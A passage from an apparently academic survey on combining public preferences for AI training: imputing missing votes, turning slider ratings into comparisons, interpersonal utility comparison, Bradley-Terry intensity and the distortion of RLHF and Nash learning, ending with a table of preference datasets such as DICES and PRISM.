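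| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b with 100 example respondents | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b with no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |

The version of MICE in the table predicts each missing answer by regression, then copies a real answer from someone with a similar prediction. It does this five times, and the differences between the completed datasets show how uncertain the filled-in answers are. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nearly the same typical error when it was given data from 100 similar respondents, but its intervals missed the true answer too often. Its results also varied more by topic. Across the 14 surveys, its success rate fell as low as 76%, while MICE's never fell below 86%. A run took about 15 minutes with the language model and 1 to 7 seconds with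 the statistical methods.

These results don't carry over directly to Polis. Holtdirk and colleagues predicted answers from demographics and ideology, without using a person's other opinions, and only one column had blanks. Kim and Lee note that methods such as MICE struggle when data are sparse. Matrix factorization looks like the sensible default for a typical vote matrix, with a language model as a fallback for statements that have few votes. With either method, a developer needs to know how far off the totals could be. In 2024, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, listed calculating a margin of error for totals that include predicted votes as an open problem. One way to approach it is to fill in the missing votes repeatedly, as MICE does.

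### Guarantees without filling anything in

Another option is to leave missing votes blank and choose more carefully which statements to ask about. Halpern and colleagues study how to select a short list of $k$ statements that represents $n$ participants. Their basic standard, justified representation, requires that if at least $n/k$ participants all agree with some statement, at least one of them agrees with something on the list. With 100 participants and five places, this applies to any 20 people who share an opinion. Choosing the most popular statements can violate the standard, since 51% of participants who vote alike could determine all five. The standard is still weak because only one member of the group has to agree with a listed statement. A stronger version requires that larger groups with more opinions in common include someone who agrees with several statements on the list.

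Incomplete votes make even the basic standard hard to guarantee. Suppose half of the participants agree only with statement 1, and the other half agree with both 2 and 3. All three statements have 50% support, but a two-statement list of 2 and 3 would contain nothing the first half agrees with. To avoid this, the platform has to determine which statements share supporters, and that requires asking the same people about at least two statements. A set of 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs, and only three of those pairs would help.

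Halpern and colleagues prove that if a platform fixes its questions before anyone votes, the number of participants it needs can grow with at least the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the number of statements would then multiply the requirement by 2,048.

The situation improves greatly if earlier votes determine what later participants see. Their algorithm keeps a provisional list and shows it to new participants along with a few other statements. It scores a list by

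$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{a_i}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the number of listed statements that participant $i$ agrees with, and a participant who agrees with none adds zero. A first statement that someone agrees with adds 1, a second adds only 1/2, and so on, so the score favours people who have nothing yet. The algorithm swaps statements in and out until no addition would raise the score by much. The number of participants needed now grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

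For 197 statements, a list of five, 20 votes per person and 95% certainty, the theorem's guarantee applies only with more than four billion participants. This is a worst-case bound, and real opinions are easier to handle. In simulations with 87 to 1,000 voters, an improved version of the algorithm met the stronger standard in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular statements failed the test in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote.

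Halpern and colleagues needed complete votes for those simulations, so they filled the gaps in the Polis data with matrix factorization. The simulated votes may therefore be more regular than real ones. In actual use, the algorithm would ask people for their votes instead of predicting them. The guarantee would not cover statements submitted too late for enough participants to vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline. They also consider predicting the missing votes and then choosing a list, but think this is unlikely to give similar guarantees.

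### Choosing questions or counting votes

Predicted votes are least controversial when they are used only to choose which statements to show participants. Small and colleagues suggest showing each participant the statements for which the model's prediction of their vote is least certain. If a prediction is wrong, the participant's actual vote corrects it.

Counting predictions as votes has precedents in what *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls virtual democracy, in which software learns stakeholders' preferences, predicts what they would choose in a new case and aggregates the predictions. Researchers have explored it for food rescue and kidney exchange. The best argument for doing the same with public votes is that the raw totals are also biased. In the example with two groups, correct predictions for the missing 50 votes would move the agreement rate from 62% to the true 48%. Goldberg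 and colleagues accept that predictions could correct for uneven voting, but warn that people may feel disenfranchised and that synthetic input could enable manipulation.

Small and colleagues would allow predictions to fill in missing votes for people who took part, preferably only where confidence is high and with the raw totals shown alongside. They reject replacing participants with simulations, and say it would be "catastrophic" for large-scale deliberation if models designed by a very different population replaced whole groups. Kim and Lee add that predicting someone's opinion without their consent may infringe their autonomy, even if the prediction is right.

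The two uses are hard to separate, because using predicted votes to choose questions creates a reason to count them as well. Polis has traditionally given everyone the same relative chance of seeing each statement at any given moment, so that totals don't depend on which group saw what. Personalised questions would break this rule, and Small and colleagues see predicted votes as a way to correct the totals afterwards. A platform could avoid the need to count predictions by reserving some of each person's questions for statements drawn at random and calculating totals only from those.

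Minorities have the most to lose if predictions are counted as votes. Small and colleagues warn of systematic errors for people whose opinions don't fit the usual ideological patterns. Kim and Lee's system was less accurate for racial minorities than for white respondents, and it was also less accurate for people with less education or income. It underestimated how much people differ within most demographic groups. Matrix factorization showed similar accuracy gaps, so dropping the language model wouldn't remove them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models correctly predicted choices between policies 70 to 77% of the time and did better for participants who were younger, liberal or college-educated.

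Flattening is much worse when a model has only a person's demographic profile. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave language models profiles of Korean citizens and compared their answers with national surveys. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options in 46 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 8% for real people who matched on those traits. A participant's own votes should give a model more information than a profile does, but not much more if the participant has cast only three.

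This is a reason to store predicted votes in training data as probabilities, separately from the votes people cast, and to require a minimum number of real votes from each opinion group before a statement can pass or fail. Otherwise a group that was rarely asked could appear to endorse a statement because a model predicted it would agree.

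## How should ratings on a scale be turned into comparisons?

A rating scale has more possible values than a vote, and people use those values differently. One rater may give 4 out of 5 to any acceptable response, while another saves it for the best response of the day. Before comparing their ratings, a developer has to decide how much of the difference comes from the responses and how much from the raters' habits.

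Survey researchers call these habits response styles. *Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) describes them as tendencies to prefer certain kinds of answer whatever the question is about. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, midpoint responding is a preference for the middle, and acquiescence is a habit of agreeing.

Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, measured two of these habits in 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Participants answered 19 items on a six-point scale, with nearly half worded in the opposite direction so that real opinions would partly cancel out. Each person's average answer measured agreeing by habit, and their number of 1s and 6s measured extreme responding. Differences between cultural groups accounted for 25% of the variation in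 agreeing and 26% of the variation in extreme responding. The rest lay within groups, so a correction by country would miss it.

A finer scale helps with some response habits, such as choosing the middle or the ends. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, compared students in 16 countries who answered on a five-point scale with others who later answered on a seven-point scale. Middle answers fell from 21.2% to 13.2% and extreme answers from 28.2% to 23.2%, and countries differed less on both. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because the middle is one option in seven instead of one in five. The surplus of agreement over disagreement barely changed, from 57.6 to 56.9 percentage points.

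### Do people rate AI responses in the same way?

Raters can't agree by habit when there is no statement to agree with, so the closest equivalent here is leniency, or giving everything a high score. The other two habits, choosing the extremes and choosing the middle, apply more directly to ratings. In the PRISM ratings, Kirk and colleagues found spikes at both ends of the slider (1 and 100) and at 50. The slider starts at 50, so a score of 50 could mean that the rater found the response middling or never moved the slider.

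Kirk and colleagues found only minor differences in scores between demographic groups. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) found clearer differences in a dataset of AI-generated images. Raters scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained experts separately marked it safe or unsafe. A higher score from East Asian or Latinx raters was a weaker sign than one from other groups that the experts would mark the image unsafe. For East Asian raters, the probability of an unsafe label did not consistently increase between scores of 1 and 3. Both groups still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did.

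Mishra and colleagues compared raters' scores first with experts' judgement and then with that of the rest of the crowd. Black raters' scores matched the crowd's judgement least well, but hadn't stood out in this way against the experts'. A group can therefore appear to misuse the scale when it actually disagrees with whoever sets the standard.

PRISM also contains a few accidental repetitions. In 40 cases, different people rated an identical response to an identical prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. In 44 cases, one person rated the same text more than once, and the scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. Scores vary much more between people than within one person's repeated ratings, but these figures don't show whether the differences between people come from their habits in using the scale or from their taste in responses.

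### Comparing one person's scores

The safest conversion compares only scores that one person gave in the same context. If a rater always gives the higher score to the response they prefer, the comparison will be the same whether they are lenient, strict or extreme.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) converts PRISM's ratings into pairs by comparing scores only within a turn (one user message and the responses to it). Any difference between two scores makes a pair, which yielded 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters.

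Like all preference labels, these pairs omit how satisfied the rater was overall and how far apart the two ratings were, so 71 against 70 counts the same as 100 against 1.

A one-point gap is weak evidence of a preference, since it is the typical difference when someone rates the same text twice. In a quarter of repeat ratings, the difference was 6.25 points or more. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend treating two scores as tied unless they differ by more than a threshold of 5 to 10 points. With a threshold of 5, about 20% of PRISM comparisons are ties.

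Sana and colleagues acknowledge that small gaps may be noisy, and say they set the threshold at 0 to keep more data. The problem is probably worst after the opening turn, when both responses come from the model the participant rated highest at the start and the scores are closer together. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 comparisons in opening turns, so at least 15,000 of the 57,750 pairs must come from later turns.

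A minimum gap removes much of this noise, but it also discards mild preferences, and it affects some raters more than others. At a threshold of 10, someone who keeps every score between 60 and 68 contributes no pairs, while someone who uses the whole slider loses few. Setting the threshold relative to each rater's spread would be fairer to cautious raters but would let in more noise, because people probably aren't more precise with a slider when they use less of it.

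The developer also has to decide what to do with ties. Suppose ten people rate responses P and Q. Three prefer P, one prefers Q and six give tied scores. Dropping the ties leaves a soft label of 3/4 = 0.75 for P and a fitted Bradley-Terry gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response gives (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6 and a gap of 0.405. Dropping ties makes the public look more decided than it is, so half-votes are the better default when raters saw both responses as equal. If the scores are tied only because a rater never moved the sliders, the tie is closer to a missing answer.

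Sana and colleagues dropped exact ties. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) did the same when making about 57,900 pairs from PRISM, but kept some information about the size of the gap between ratings by sorting the gaps into four bins and adding the result to the reward model's loss. A large gap strongly predicted that the model would get a pair right if it had trained on that pair, but gap size made little difference on new pairs except at the extremes. Including gap size in the loss therefore didn't teach the model to recognise clear preferences in general.

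### Why some raters produce more pairs

Four different scores in one turn make six pairs, while two make one. Suppose one participant has six conversations, each with four responses in the opening turn and two in each of three later turns. Their ratings make 6 × (6 + 3) = 54 pairs. Another participant has two conversations, each with four responses in the opening turn and two in a single later turn, which makes 2 × (6 + 1) = 14 pairs. If every pair counts equally, the first participant has almost four times as much influence.

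Response styles also affect these totals. Someone who scores four responses 50, 50, 50 and 80 produces three pairs instead of six, so habitually choosing the midpoint reduces their influence even though every comparison is within one person.

Dividing each pair's weight by the rater's number of pairs gives everyone the same total influence. Sana and colleagues do this in both of their methods for making the data more representative, before any weighting for demographics. Their baseline, which uses all of PRISM, skips this step, so the reweighted version of the same data differs from it in both the division and the demographic weighting. A drawback of the division is that if someone has only two pairs, each gets half of a full person's weight, even if it came from an accidental rating.

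### Two raters and three winners

Comparing ratings from the same person is enough to produce preference labels. A developer who wants one score per response has to combine ratings from different people, and the result can depend on how they are combined. In this invented example, Ana and Ben rate four responses on a slider from 1 to 5, recorded to one decimal place. Ana uses the whole scale, while Ben stays between 3 and 4.

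| Response | Ana | Ben | Raw average | Average standardised score | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 3.0 | **4.00** | -0.22 | 2.5 |
| Q | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.90 | **0.47** | 2.5 |
| R | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.00 | 0.09 | **2.0** |
| S | 1.0 | 3.9 | 2.45 | -0.35 | 3.0 |

P wins on the raw average because Ana's one-point preference for P over Q outweighs Ben's 0.8-point preference for Q. To standardise a score $s$, the developer subtracts the rater's mean $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $d$:

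$$z = \frac{s - m}{d}$$

Ben's standard deviation is 0.40 and Ana's is 1.58, so his 0.8 points now count for about two standard deviations and Q wins. With ranking, R wins, because Ben's tiny differences between R, S and Q count as full steps, while Ana's two-point drop from Q to R counts as only one.

Making pairs with a threshold of 0 also favours R, which wins four of its six comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least 0.5 removes Ben's three closest pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining pairs ranks Q first. Q has the strongest case if differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are mostly noise, but the case for R is stronger if Ben chose his ratings carefully.

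### What standardising and ranking erase

Standardising removes differences in leniency and spread between participants, but either can reflect real differences in how well the models serve them. Kirk and colleagues describe an optimist who scores everything high and a pessimist who scores everything low. The pessimist may be strict, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. In PRISM, refusals scored about 9 points lower than other responses, after adjusting for features such as length and formatting. A participant whose questions models often refuse would therefore have a lower average because of those refusals, and subtracting that average would hide the problem.

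Smith and colleagues also warn that standardising within each person can remove real differences along with rating habits. It works poorly when each person gives few ratings, because the mean and spread are then mostly noise. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, as saying that adjusting reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful".

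Kirk and colleagues got the same ranking of the 21 models in PRISM from raw scores as from standardised ones. This is reassuring about overall averages, which pool many raters, but a preference dataset needs judgements of individual responses, and those often come from a single person.

Converting each person's scores to ranks removes the effects of uneven steps on the scale, leniency and spread. Harzing and colleagues prefer ranking to rating for this reason. When students ranked solutions to workplace problems, their countries also grouped together much as earlier research on culture would predict. But ranks lose the same information as preference labels do.

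Wang and Shah prove that scores can contain useful information that ranks lose, even when nothing is known about how each person distorts the scale. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Nobody has compared the items, so a developer using only ranks would have to guess which is better and would be right half the time.

Now suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8 in the right direction. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 0.3 and 0.8, a gap of 0.5 in the wrong direction. The correct gap is always the larger of the two possible gaps when they point in opposite directions, provided each reviewer would score the better item higher. Wang and Shah therefore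 pick the higher-scoring item with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2}$$

where $g$ is the size of the gap and $w$ is any function that rises with it and stays between 0 and 1. With $w(g) = g/(1+g)$, the developer is right 72% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second, or 52.8% overall. The gain is small, and the proof depends on random assignment. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the guarantee doesn't cover comparisons between them.

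### Personal thresholds and shared cases

An ordinal model tries to learn how each person uses the scale. It assumes that every response has an underlying quality and that every rater has a personal threshold for each score. In one version, the probability that rater $j$ gives response $i$ a score of at least $k$ is

$$P(s_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(q_i - t_{jk})$$

where $q_i$ is the response's quality and $t_{jk}$ is the rater's threshold for $k$. A strict rater has high thresholds, and someone who avoids the ends of the scale has a very low threshold for the second-lowest score and a very high one for the top score. Unlike standardising, the model can correct for uneven steps, such as a rater for whom moving from 3 to 4 takes far more than moving from 2 to 3.

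The drawback is that the model gives each response a single level of quality. Mishra and colleagues object that models with a common scale treat real differences in perception as residual error. If half of the raters find a joke harmless and half find it cruel, the model estimates a middling quality and treats both halves as imprecise. The model also needs a lot of data. A 100-point slider has 99 thresholds per person, but PRISM has only about 49 scores per person, so a developer would have to group the scores into a few bins or assume that raters have similar thresholds.

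Anchoring vignettes directly measure how each person uses the scale. Everyone rates the same described case, and the developer interprets each person's other scores relative to their rating of that case. Suppose two people rate a sample response 40 and 70, and both rate another response 60. Their identical scores mean different things, because the first person placed the other response above the sample and the second placed it below.

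Adjusting each person's ratings by their score for a shared sample response removes differences in scale use only if everyone sees the sample in the same way. If the sample is about abortion, a low score may express a moral objection, and the correction would treat that objection as strictness and raise the person's other scores. A sample on an uncontroversial topic is safer, but people may use the scale differently for it than for political responses.

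PRISM has no planned vignettes, but eight participants who wrote "hello" received an identical short greeting, which works much like one. Their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. People have little to disagree about in a greeting, so much of this range probably comes from how they use the slider, though some may come from the other responses shown beside it. A new consultation could ask everyone for a few extra ratings to cover two or three such cases.

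*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to fix the scale of a reward model, adding labels for whether each response passes a low bar and a high bar. The labels come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they tie the scores to those models' standards and don't measure how any participant uses a scale.

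## Does a strong opinion count for more than a weak one?

In the earlier example, 60 of 100 participants prefer response X, a balanced summary, and 40 prefer response Y, which argues for one side. Suppose each of the 60 gains 1 unit of satisfaction from getting X instead of Y, and each of the 40 gains 3 units from getting Y instead of X. The totals are 60 for X and 120 for Y, so Y wins. If the developer rescales everyone's gain to the same size, the totals are 60 and 40, and X wins. The votes are the same in both calculations, so the developer can't tell from them which calculation is right.

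### Comparing satisfaction between people

The first calculation assumes that one person's unit is worth as much as another's. The economist Lionel Robbins rejected this assumption in 1932: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) quotes this passage and a similar statement by Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions.

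By Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule based only on people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of mild conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sen (1999) explains in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that the theorem still holds if the gaps in each person's utility (a number for how well off an outcome leaves them) can be measured but not compared between people. So a developer with strength ratings, such as CoVal's from -10 to 10, must also compare one person's points with another's or give up one of Arrow's other conditions.

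John Harsanyi thought the sceptics exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utility between people. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare concert ticket and asking which friend would enjoy it most. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, but the same psychological laws apply to everyone, so one person can estimate another's enjoyment. The estimate can be wrong and still be meaningful. He accepts that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much pleasure other people really get from abstract art that the observer doesn't enjoy. Judging how much a stranger minds a one-sided answer about basic income is probably harder than choosing a friend for the concert.

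Sen argues that rough comparisons are often enough. Nero surely gained less from burning Rome than the other Romans lost in total, and we can judge this without measuring the gains and losses exactly. In the 60/40 example, Y has the larger total if each of its supporters gains more than 60/40 = 1.5 times as much as each supporter of X. A developer who is confident that the ratio is at least 2 can therefore conclude that Y has the larger total without knowing the exact ratio. With a 90/10 split, the ratio would have to exceed 9.

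Sen also warns that people who have long been deprived can come to want less and take pleasure in small things. By the same reasoning, participants whom chatbots have always served badly may report only mild preferences because they have learned to expect little.

List agrees with the sceptics that evidence alone can't determine how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. But he likens the problem to translation, where several schemes can fit everything that speakers do and people choose between them by convention. People can settle comparisons of satisfaction in a similar way, by tying utility to something observable or by deciding that certain situations should count equally.

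### Giving everyone the same range

Range normalization is a convention of this kind. It gives each person's favourite option a 1 and their least favourite a 0, puts the others in between, and adds up the results. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares this to giving every voter one vote and an equal say. Neither the rule nor this defence depends on people feeling equally strongly. Even Robbins might have tolerated it, since in the preface to his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) he describes the assumptions behind figures such as national income as "essentially conventional" and has no objection to the calculations if people understand this.

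With only two options, range normalization removes intensity. Each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the result is a majority count. Adding a third option, such as a rude response Z that everyone ranks last, restores some intensity because people can rate the gap between the first two relative to it.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 supporters of X | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of 40 supporters of Y | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
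| Total | 88 | **94** | 0 |

Y now wins, although X wins by 60 to 40 without Z. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this sensitivity to options that are worse for everyone. In a preference dataset, whoever picks the other responses on the screen could therefore affect the winner.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two versions of the rule by relaxing different conditions of Arrow's. One scales each person's utility over the options on offer, and the other scales it over every option possible in the setting. They borrow an example in which four children would each get 1,001 toys under option x and 1,000 under option y, while a fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If utilities are scaled over x and y alone, x wins by four to one. If each of the four children's scales also includes an outcome in which that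 child dies, one extra toy becomes almost worthless and y wins. The second version seems better for rare, serious harms, but it requires participants to judge responses they aren't shown.

Rescaling is harder to defend when the numbers already have a common meaning. In an example from *Rational Bargaining* (2026), one person values an item at $100 and another values it at $50. Giving the item to the first person seems reasonable, but a rule that ignores differences in scale has to treat both people as if they valued it at $50.

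### How the Bradley-Terry model reads intensity

The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a score gap from how consistently people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one. Nearly everyone would also choose accurate health information over dangerous advice. The model gives both improvements the same large gap, though the second matters far more. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, which doesn't show how often people would choose each response, so any difference in strength has to be inferred from patterns across other pairs.

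When labels come from many people, a divided public and one with weak preferences can produce the same gap, as the 60/40 example showed. Which option the model ranks first can even depend on how consistently people choose. To show this, we rescale the gains in that example so that supporters of X gain 1/3 and supporters of Y gain 1. We assume each person chooses their favourite with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{gain})$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices.

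| | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of X who choose X | 73% | 99% |
| Supporters of Y who choose X | 5% | 0% |
| Everyone who chooses X | 45.8% | 59.6% |
| Fitted gap for X over Y | -0.17 | 0.39 |

At $\beta = 3$, people who barely prefer X often choose Y, so the labels contain some information about how strong preferences are, and Y wins. At $\beta = 15$, nearly everyone chooses their favourite, and X wins. Labels from more careful raters are less noisy but contain less information about how strongly people feel.

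### Distortion

At $\beta = 15$, a policy trained on these labels would favour X, which has an average utility of 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Y has an average utility of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, twice as much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the largest such ratio over all possible populations, when the method has unlimited comparisons. The ratio is the best average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method achieves the best average utility for every population.

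They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$. Their central quantity is

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.53 at $\beta = 5$ and 7.5 at $\beta = 15$. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\beta)$ when there are many possible responses.

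Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons, without scoring individual responses. This policy may mix several responses. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. If the policy can move any distance from the reference policy, their distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$ and at most $D(\beta)^2$. If the policy has to stay close to the reference policy, as it normally does, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. For some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit.

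An example with $\beta = 5$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.5% of people get utility 1 from response A and nothing from any other, while the remaining 97.5% get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. When A is compared with another response, the minority nearly always chooses A, and the majority chooses the other response only slightly more than half the time. These effects almost exactly cancel, so every pair of responses splits about 50/50, and the labels can't show that A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others.

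The upper limit for Nash learning comes from the shape of $\sigma$, which is steepest at zero and flattens towards both ends. If it were a straight line, the share of people choosing one response over another would depend only on the two average utilities, and comparisons would reveal which was higher. Gölz and colleagues therefore put straight lines above and below the curve. The upper line gives

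$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \le \beta\left(\tfrac14 U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12}{\beta}$$

where $p(x \succ y)$ is the share who choose $x$, and $U$ is average utility. The same inequality works for policies. Let $x$ be the Nash policy and $y$ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half of the comparisons, so the left side is at least zero and $\tfrac14 U(x) \ge \ell\, U(y)$. The best policy can therefore be at most $1/(4\ell)$ times as good, which equals $D(\beta)$. Without the limit on how far the policy can move, the standard method picks the response that wins most often against the dataset's mix of responses. The proof has to use that mix as an intermediate step, which adds a second factor of $D(\beta)$.

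The exponential result arises when the responses in the dataset differ from those the reference policy usually produces. Suppose most comparisons involve response C, which the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits the comparisons with C and can get the order of A and B wrong, even though those are the only responses the policy can realistically produce.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with a real public. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured distortion with other people's ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. A version that can give different groups different responses reduced this to 1.08, but it requires knowing which groups each user belongs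 to.

### Asking people how much they care

A developer can instead ask people directly how strongly they feel. Rating scales are the easiest way to do this, but people use them differently. A budget of points makes people choose between issues. Someone with 100 points to divide among ten prompts might put 60 on a medical question and almost none on a recipe. Everyone gets the same total, so a budget shows what each person cares about most, but not who cares more overall.

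In quadratic voting, the cost of voting on an issue is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a participant can buy ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people are discouraged from spending everything on one issue unless they care about it far more than the rest. The weakness is that this pricing rewards fake accounts and vote trading, because ten votes cost one person 100 credits but cost two people who buy five each only 50 in total.

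Labellers can express the strength of their preferences in a shared unit by putting a price on them. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6 to 10% longer than ordinary labelling. In one test, labellers also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO.

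That is good evidence that the amounts contain useful information about one person's priorities, but it doesn't show that they are a fair way to combine a public's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling the developer's preference. In a consultation, $5 means less to a rich participant than to a poor one. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, reduces the effect of wealth but also removes real differences in how much people care.

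Willingness to wait, for example through a delay before getting the preferred response, depends less on wealth than willingness to pay does, though people also have unequal amounts of free time. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses time without asking annotators for anything extra, by treating a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. It can compare times only within the same annotator, so that slow readers don't appear indifferent.

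### Exaggeration

If stronger opinions count for more, people have a reason to overstate theirs. Aziz notes that when a rule adds up raw utilities, whoever reports the highest numbers for everything gets everything. A shared range prevents this, but people can still exaggerate within it. In the example with the rude response Z, honest ratings make Y win by 94 to 88. If seven of the 60 supporters of X lower their rating of Y from 0.9 to 0, Y's total falls to 87.7 and X wins. If all supporters of X rate Y at 0 and all supporters of Y rate X at 0, X wins by 60 to 40, the same result as a majority vote. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* says that no way of rescaling and adding utilities is immune to lying, unless one person decides everything.

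Whitfill and Slocum found that the rescaled amounts formed a smooth distribution with one peak and few extreme values, so their labellers don't seem to have exaggerated wildly. But the labellers were doing a paid task and had no obvious reason to care which side of a political dispute won. They also never had to pay the sums they named, and people tend to name higher sums when payment is hypothetical. Dividing a person's answers by the standard deviation of those answers corrects for exaggeration if they inflate every answer by the same proportion, but not if they inflate only the issue they are campaigning about.

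### Training on the size of a preference

Once a developer has a measure of intensity, the simplest way to use it is as a margin in the reward-model loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big)$$

With $m = 2$, a score gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.05, and the gap must reach 5 for the loss to fall to 0.05. Strong preferences therefore push the scores further apart. Whitfill and Slocum point out that two earlier methods that use the size of a preference, DPO with an offset and REBEL, took that size from a reward model trained on ordinary labels rather than from people.

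The proposed loss is the squared difference between the score gap and the stated amount. On a separate set of real labels, a model trained with this loss produced the preferred response about as often as DPO did (51.6% against 51.1%). Weighting each case by the amount at stake raised the rates to 56.7% for this model and 52.8% for DPO. The model did worse on style, which suggests that training traded minor improvements for major ones.

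For a group, the squared loss makes the fitted gap equal to the average stated amount. In the 60/40 example this is 0.6 × 1 - 0.4 × 3 = -0.6, so Y wins. But if a single supporter of X claimed a gain of 62 instead of 1, the average would rise to 0.01 and X would win. The median would prevent this, but here it is 1 in favour of X, so the stronger feelings of the 40 would again have no effect.

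## Who disagrees with whom in the public preference datasets?

If most of the minority in the 60/40 example share a religion or a country, a developer can look for that group in other data and check how a trained model treats it. If the minority is scattered across every group, demographic data won't help find them. Many preference datasets include no information about the people who provided the labels, but four recent ones include at least some.

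### Four datasets

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety judgments on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. In the part called DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of its 123 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

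PRISM, the source of the slider ratings discussed earlier, links each rating to a detailed profile of the participant. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose the best of four responses. The researchers supplied some of the prompts so that many people could judge the same one, and the participants supplied the rest.

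*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) paired short questions with images, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. Local raters judged whether a model's answer was safe and, separately, whether it was culturally appropriate. Encouraging the gift is safe but inappropriate in Chinese cultural contexts, because in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds almost the same as "attending a funeral".

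| Dataset | People | Prompts | Judgment | People per item | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 173 in the US and India | Provocative conversations | Safe, unsafe or unsure | 60–70 | Country, gender, race, age, education |
| DICES-350 | 104 in the US, after removals | Provocative conversations | Safe, unsafe or unsure | 104 | Gender, race, age |
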